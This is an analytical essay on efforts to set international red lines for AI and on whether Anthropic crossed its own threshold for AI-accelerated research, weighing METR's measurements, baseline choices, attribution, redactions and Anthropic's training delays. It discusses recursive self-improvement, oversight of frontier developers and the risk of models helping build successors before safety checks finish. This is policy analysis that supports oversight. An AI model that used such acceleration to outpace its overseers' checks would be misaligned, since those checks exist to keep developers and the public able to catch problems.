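Governments appear certain to miss the deadline. Five weeks before it, at a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking them to begin discussions on a common framework for managing AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted the framework within a year. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* describes the summit's declaration as a political appeal and finds no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

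The campaign's idea has nevertheless gained support. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called for international red lines on 7 September, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*. Two weeks later, the leaders of Finland and Norway published a joint call for control of the most advanced models. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) counted 22 signatories, not including the United States, China, Britain or France. The signatories proposed that UN members explore a new institution that could bring governments together when AI crosses defined capability thresholds. The call isn't binding and doesn't specify those thresholds.

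Three days after that call, a group of organisations, including two of the Red Lines organisers, published AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). They complained that "the companies set, measure, and judge their own limits" on AI that improves itself. They want governments to use the companies' existing limits as the basis for a common threshold that independent experts can verify. Governments would not have to start from nothing, but they would inherit the companies' vague wording unless they made it more precise.

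The Paris Call of 9 November includes companies as well as governments. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), developers promised to let qualified outside experts evaluate their models and to create ways to shut them down. The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive test results. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed, but CeSIA, a French group that helped organise the Red Lines campaign, said the text lacked teeth, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

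Emmanuel Macron, the French president, argued in a message to the Barbados summit that companies should have to accept the Paris principles before they can sell in a market, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Like the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, this requirement would make it costly to stay outside the agreement. It would work best if the participating markets were too large for AI companies to ignore, and if inspectors could check what the companies did before release as well as what they sold.

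Governments can take a long time to agree on even a fairly clear red line. UN discussions of autonomous weapons began in 2013. Shortly before the Barbados summit, the countries negotiating in Geneva extended their talks until 2028.

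## A test case: Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Most of the AI companies' thresholds contain no numbers, but one of Anthropic's does. It concerns the speed of AI progress inside the company. METR, an independent group that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks with the internal data. If people can tell when any threshold has been crossed, they should be able to tell with this one.

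### The definition

The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026 defines "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the definition as two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as at the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research.
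- The speed-up is plausibly attributable to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Several words here matter as much as the number. Anthropic can cross the threshold before any existing model shows a doubling, because the wording is "expects". "Fastest" makes the threshold harder to reach, since the company has to beat its best earlier period rather than its average one. "Plausibly" makes it easier to reach, because nobody has to prove that AI caused the speed-up.

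Reaching the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then the company plans to have made its AI much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. Precautions are needed at this point because each new model arrives sooner than the last, which leaves less time to check that it is safe before it helps build its successor. Suppose a new model arrives every six months and takes four months to check. At twice the pace, one arrives every three months, so each model starts work on the next before anyone has finished checking it.

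### Anthropic's risk reports and share filing

Under the third version of its policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, as Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In the first report, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed this argument in May and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

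Part of the evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research long before it could do all of it, which is the situation the July definition describes.

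METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests showed that Opus 4.6 could not do such research in important fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic relied heavily on evidence outsiders couldn't see, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. Anthropic was probably right, but it had not given readers a good reason to believe its conclusion. That did little harm while the model was far from the threshold, but weak evidence matters more when a model is close to it.

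The next risk report, published in August, covered events up to 15 July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said that AI made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the research was twice as fast as it would have been without AI. This differs slightly from the comparison in the policy, which is with the earlier speed of research. If new ideas are getting harder to find, research without AI would have slowed by now, so AI could double the speed of research without making it twice as fast as before.

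Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) finds the company noticeably less confident in that rating because models had saturated its best tests, scoring so well that the tests could no longer distinguish a good model from a better one. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, adds that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could request an outside review of the report but had not done so.

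The published estimates then rose within weeks. In the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. In the card for Haiku 5.5, it estimated 1.7 times.

Anthropic told investors in an amended share filing on 2 November that it "may imminently meet" the definition. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company based this judgement on internal estimates and its expectations for future models, not on current models. Anthropic also warned that its data on the pace of progress arrive late. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* adds that the company admitted it had not always recognised a significant acceleration immediately and might fail to do so again.

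According to the same filing, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day from July to September 2026 as in 2024. Code volume is a poor measure of progress, because a program ten times as long isn't ten times as useful, and much of AI research consists of deciding what to try and waiting for experiments to finish. If progress were measured this way, Anthropic would have passed the threshold long before.

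### What METR measured

METR worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October and published two reports on 5 November. It had scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently Anthropic trained its models, figures for computing power and staffing, and about 15 interviews with key employees. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

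METR's main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A reference page, *Epoch AI*, explains that this version draws on about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal, so its scores aren't comparable with the public ones. Both versions use item response theory, a method for comparing people who have sat different exams. In a common form of the method, the expected score of a model with capability $C$ on a test of difficulty $D$ is

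$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

where $\alpha$ measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model that scores 50% has a capability equal to the test's difficulty. With $\alpha = 1$, a model 4 units above the difficulty scores 98%, and one 5 units above it scores 99%. Saturated tests therefore reveal very little, and Anthropic needs a steady supply of harder ones to keep the index informative.

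METR found that since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had made about two years of progress in one year. METR also considered other evidence and judged overall that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3.

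The size of the speed-up surprised some close observers. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

The day after METR's reports came out, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had apparently already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report, so she relied on the public findings and the wording of the policy.

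The estimate of 1.9 is slightly below 2, and the interval extends well to both sides. If we treat the interval as describing how likely each value is, a rough calculation gives about a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2, so the measurement alone doesn't show that Anthropic had crossed the line. Cotra's conclusion looks stronger once we count expectations, because a company that is improving 1.9 times as fast as before, and getting more help from AI with every model, has good reason to expect to reach 2 soon.

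### How the baseline decides the answer

The ratio depends as much on the old rate as on the new one. Suppose Anthropic's models are now gaining 28.5 points a year on its index. With the baselines in this illustrative table, the same progress gives different answers:

| Earlier rate, in points a year | Present rate divided by earlier rate | Has progress at least doubled? |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 2.2 | Yes |
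| 15 | 1.9 | Almost |
| 19 | 1.5 | No |

Disagreement about which months to count could produce all these baselines. METR's comparison period lasted 19 months. If models gained 8 points a year for the first seven months and 19 points a year for the next twelve, the average would be about 15. Using that average as the baseline would give a ratio of 1.9, while using only the faster twelve months would give 1.5. The policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate, so the answer would depend on whether twelve months counted as sustained and whether AI was already contributing much by then.

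Some evidence suggests that the pace changed during METR's comparison period. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models appeared in late 2024. These models write out intermediate steps before they answer. METR acknowledges that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). A slow baseline would make the later speed-up look larger than it was.

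So the threshold is less precise than the number in its definition makes it appear. Two analysts could agree on every score and still disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. A fixed baseline would remove much of this disagreement. If Anthropic had written in July that the earlier rate was 15 points a year, the threshold would have been 30 points a year, and nobody could have changed it later by choosing different months for the baseline.

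### Which models and which tests count

The result also depends on models that outsiders can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR had data on three recent unreleased models, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October. When METR added the newest models, the estimate rose from 1.7, the figure in the Haiku card, to 1.9.

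The record of released models alone also fits a different explanation, in which capabilities jumped once, with the Mythos models, and otherwise improved at the old pace. The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* discusses this jump in the spring of 2026. A commenter pointed out that the next Opus model, Opus 4.7, returned to the earlier trend. Another possibility raised in the comments is that Mythos was simply a much larger model, which would bring a one-time gain rather than a lasting increase in the pace of progress. The newer internal models make this less likely, but the public can't test them.

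The tests are another source of doubt. METR warns that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check, such as writing a program that runs correctly. Developers can train AI on such tasks by letting it try many times and rewarding correct answers. This method is harder to apply to choosing a good research question, because the result may take months to appear and experts may disagree about it.

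Suppose half of a model's useful abilities are easy to check and improve 1.9 times as fast as before, while the other half improve at the old pace. If both halves matter equally and used to improve at the same pace, overall progress is 1.45 times as fast. The policy refers to overall capabilities, so doubling the pace of progress on easy-to-check tasks alone would not be enough to meet the threshold.

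The Epoch AI measure that showed no acceleration gives this worry some support. It uses WeirdML V2, a test that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent training has not focused on work under such conditions, which may be why progress on the test hasn't sped up. But Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data on this test and could easily have missed a change. METR also says its own estimate might be too low, because automating more research tasks could speed up progress further.

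### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Even a proven doubling would meet the definition only if AI was a plausible cause. METR is confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training compute did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez reports that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, but it considers the figure very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

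With the illustrative baseline of 15 points a year, the rate of progress has risen by 13.5 points, to 28.5. If 80% of the increase comes from AI, AI has added 10.8 points. Without the other causes, the rate would have been 25.8 points a year, or about 1.7 times the baseline, so AI alone would not have doubled the pace. That falls short if the definition requires AI to account for the whole doubling, but not if AI only has to be its main cause. "Plausibly attributable to AI" fits the looser reading better, but a company that wanted to deny it had crossed the threshold could defend the stricter one.

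Cotra works out how productive researchers would have to be for AI to double overall progress. AI capabilities grow through better software and more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute 1 unit of growth a year. If compute still contributes 1, software has to contribute 3 to double the total from 2 to 4, so it must improve three times as fast. If software used to contribute two thirds of the growth, it would have to improve two and a half times as fast.

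In the simple formula that Cotra uses for software research, labour $L$ and compute for experiments $C$ are equally important, so the amount of effective research is

$$R = \sqrt{L \times C}$$

With the same $C$, doubling the amount of research requires four times as much labour, and tripling it requires nine times as much, so Cotra arrives at a range of four to nine. Researchers find the easiest ideas first and have been using them up faster than before, so she thinks the necessary increase today may be about tenfold, as if every researcher had ten days for each day that passed in the outside world.

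This matches what staff report surprisingly well. In informal Slack polls, those who used the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. But METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a gain in one person's productivity is not the same as a gain in the company's. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raised similar objections to an earlier survey, asking exactly what people had been asked and how long they had spent answering.

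Cotra's figure also depends heavily on how much labour contributes to research relative to compute. If labour counted for 30% and compute for 70%, tripling the research would take about 39 times as much labour, which almost nobody claims. So although Cotra's calculation agrees with the polls, neither strongly supports the other.

The best evidence on attribution is not public. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information before publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

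Anthropic's explanation for the redactions is reasonable. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. This may be a general problem for thresholds like this one, since evidence that AI has sped up research will often reveal how.

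### Anthropic's own determination

McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stood against its policy. Anthropic gave its determination sooner, in a second amendment to the share filing on 10 November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as having determined that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The determination did not rest on current models. The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

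Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic's research is going. The definition allows this, which seems sensible for an early warning. Suppose progress doubles overnight from 15 to 30 points a year, and any one model can score 4 points above or below the trend by chance. After three months, the models are less than 4 points ahead of the old trend, which could still be luck. After a year they are 15 points ahead and the change is obvious, but by then the company has made two years of progress at the old rate.

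Waiting for clear observations would therefore delay the warning. Relying on expectations makes it earlier, but outsiders can't check what a company expects from models that don't exist yet. Anthropic could make its judgement easier to assess by publishing its baseline and the rate it forecasts for the next six months. Outsiders could then divide the forecast rate by the baseline, and later check the forecast's accuracy.

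Anthropic could have used the uncertainty in its own favour. It wrote the definition, held the data, chose what METR could publish and made the final decision. It could also have defended a decision to wait, because METR's best estimate on the index was slightly short of a doubling and no released model had met the threshold. Anthropic still declared the threshold crossed, which is evidence against the fear that a company will always deny reaching its own limits.

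This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because Anthropic made the declaration nine days before its shares began trading, in the kind of document where companies tend to list every possible danger, and some investors may regard very fast progress as good news. The declaration also didn't require Anthropic to give up its most valuable work. The company might find it harder to admit reaching a threshold that required it to stop training.

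On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. After training any model that advanced the frontier, the company would also wait 14 days before using it for research on later models, except for safety work. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse, and Amodei wanted Congress to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

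Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic disclosed a training delay of "more than a month" in its share filing of 26 October, two weeks before it said it had met the threshold, so it would be a mistake to attribute the delay to meeting the threshold. The article also objects that outsiders never saw the original training date, can't observe when training starts, and can't check whether the company keeps to its 14-day rule. The company may still have postponed training because it expected to meet the threshold, which is how an early warning should work.

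Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, but it would only slow the growth, as delayed neutrons did in Fermi's pile. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, extra gains grow 2.25-fold in a year. Adding a 14-day wait to each cycle reduces this to about 2.1-fold, and a 90-day wait reduces it to about 1.7-fold.

Amodei's proposal would let a qualified outside agency extend the waiting period. Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei doesn't say how to keep the officials honest, and that big laboratories with many lawyers would end up writing the rules. An agency would still have less to gain than Anthropic from a particular answer, but it would need access to the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report, and staff who could interpret it.

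### Why crossing the line does not show where danger begins

METR judged whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold separately from whether its models were dangerous. In its second report of 5 November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold by then. If METR is right on both points, Anthropic crossed the threshold in the summer without noticing, and no serious harm followed.

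This is consistent with the threshold being useful, because a safety margin is supposed to put the line well before the danger, but it doesn't show that the margin is wide enough. Low risk in July is weak evidence about the risk from the models Anthropic has finished since then, or from the ones those models will help build.

A doubling of the pace of progress has no special importance in theories of self-improvement. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a feedback loop of strength 0.5 eventually doubles the pace and then holds it there. A self-sustaining loop would also double the pace, then push it much higher. A single measurement of twice the old pace fits both cases, so researchers would have to see whether the pace levelled off or kept rising after outside inputs had stopped growing faster.

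METR saw no major bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident, because its understanding had changed several times during the study. Cotra's simple extrapolation, in which the acceleration keeps feeding itself, leads to superintelligence within a year. That follows if the feedback stays strong enough, which is a good reason to prepare, but the doubling is not evidence that it will.

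Like the edge of Carlsmith's safety range, the dangerous speed depends on safety work. In a hypothetical case where a new model used to arrive every six months, a company that needs one month to check each model can keep up at six times the old pace, but a company that needs five months falls behind above 1.2 times. The second company would fall behind well before it reached Anthropic's threshold, while the first could still keep up well past it.

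Anthropic could therefore measure its rate of progress perfectly and still not know how close it was to danger. It would also need to measure how long its safety work takes, how many problems the checks miss, and how much harm a missed problem could do before anyone corrected it.
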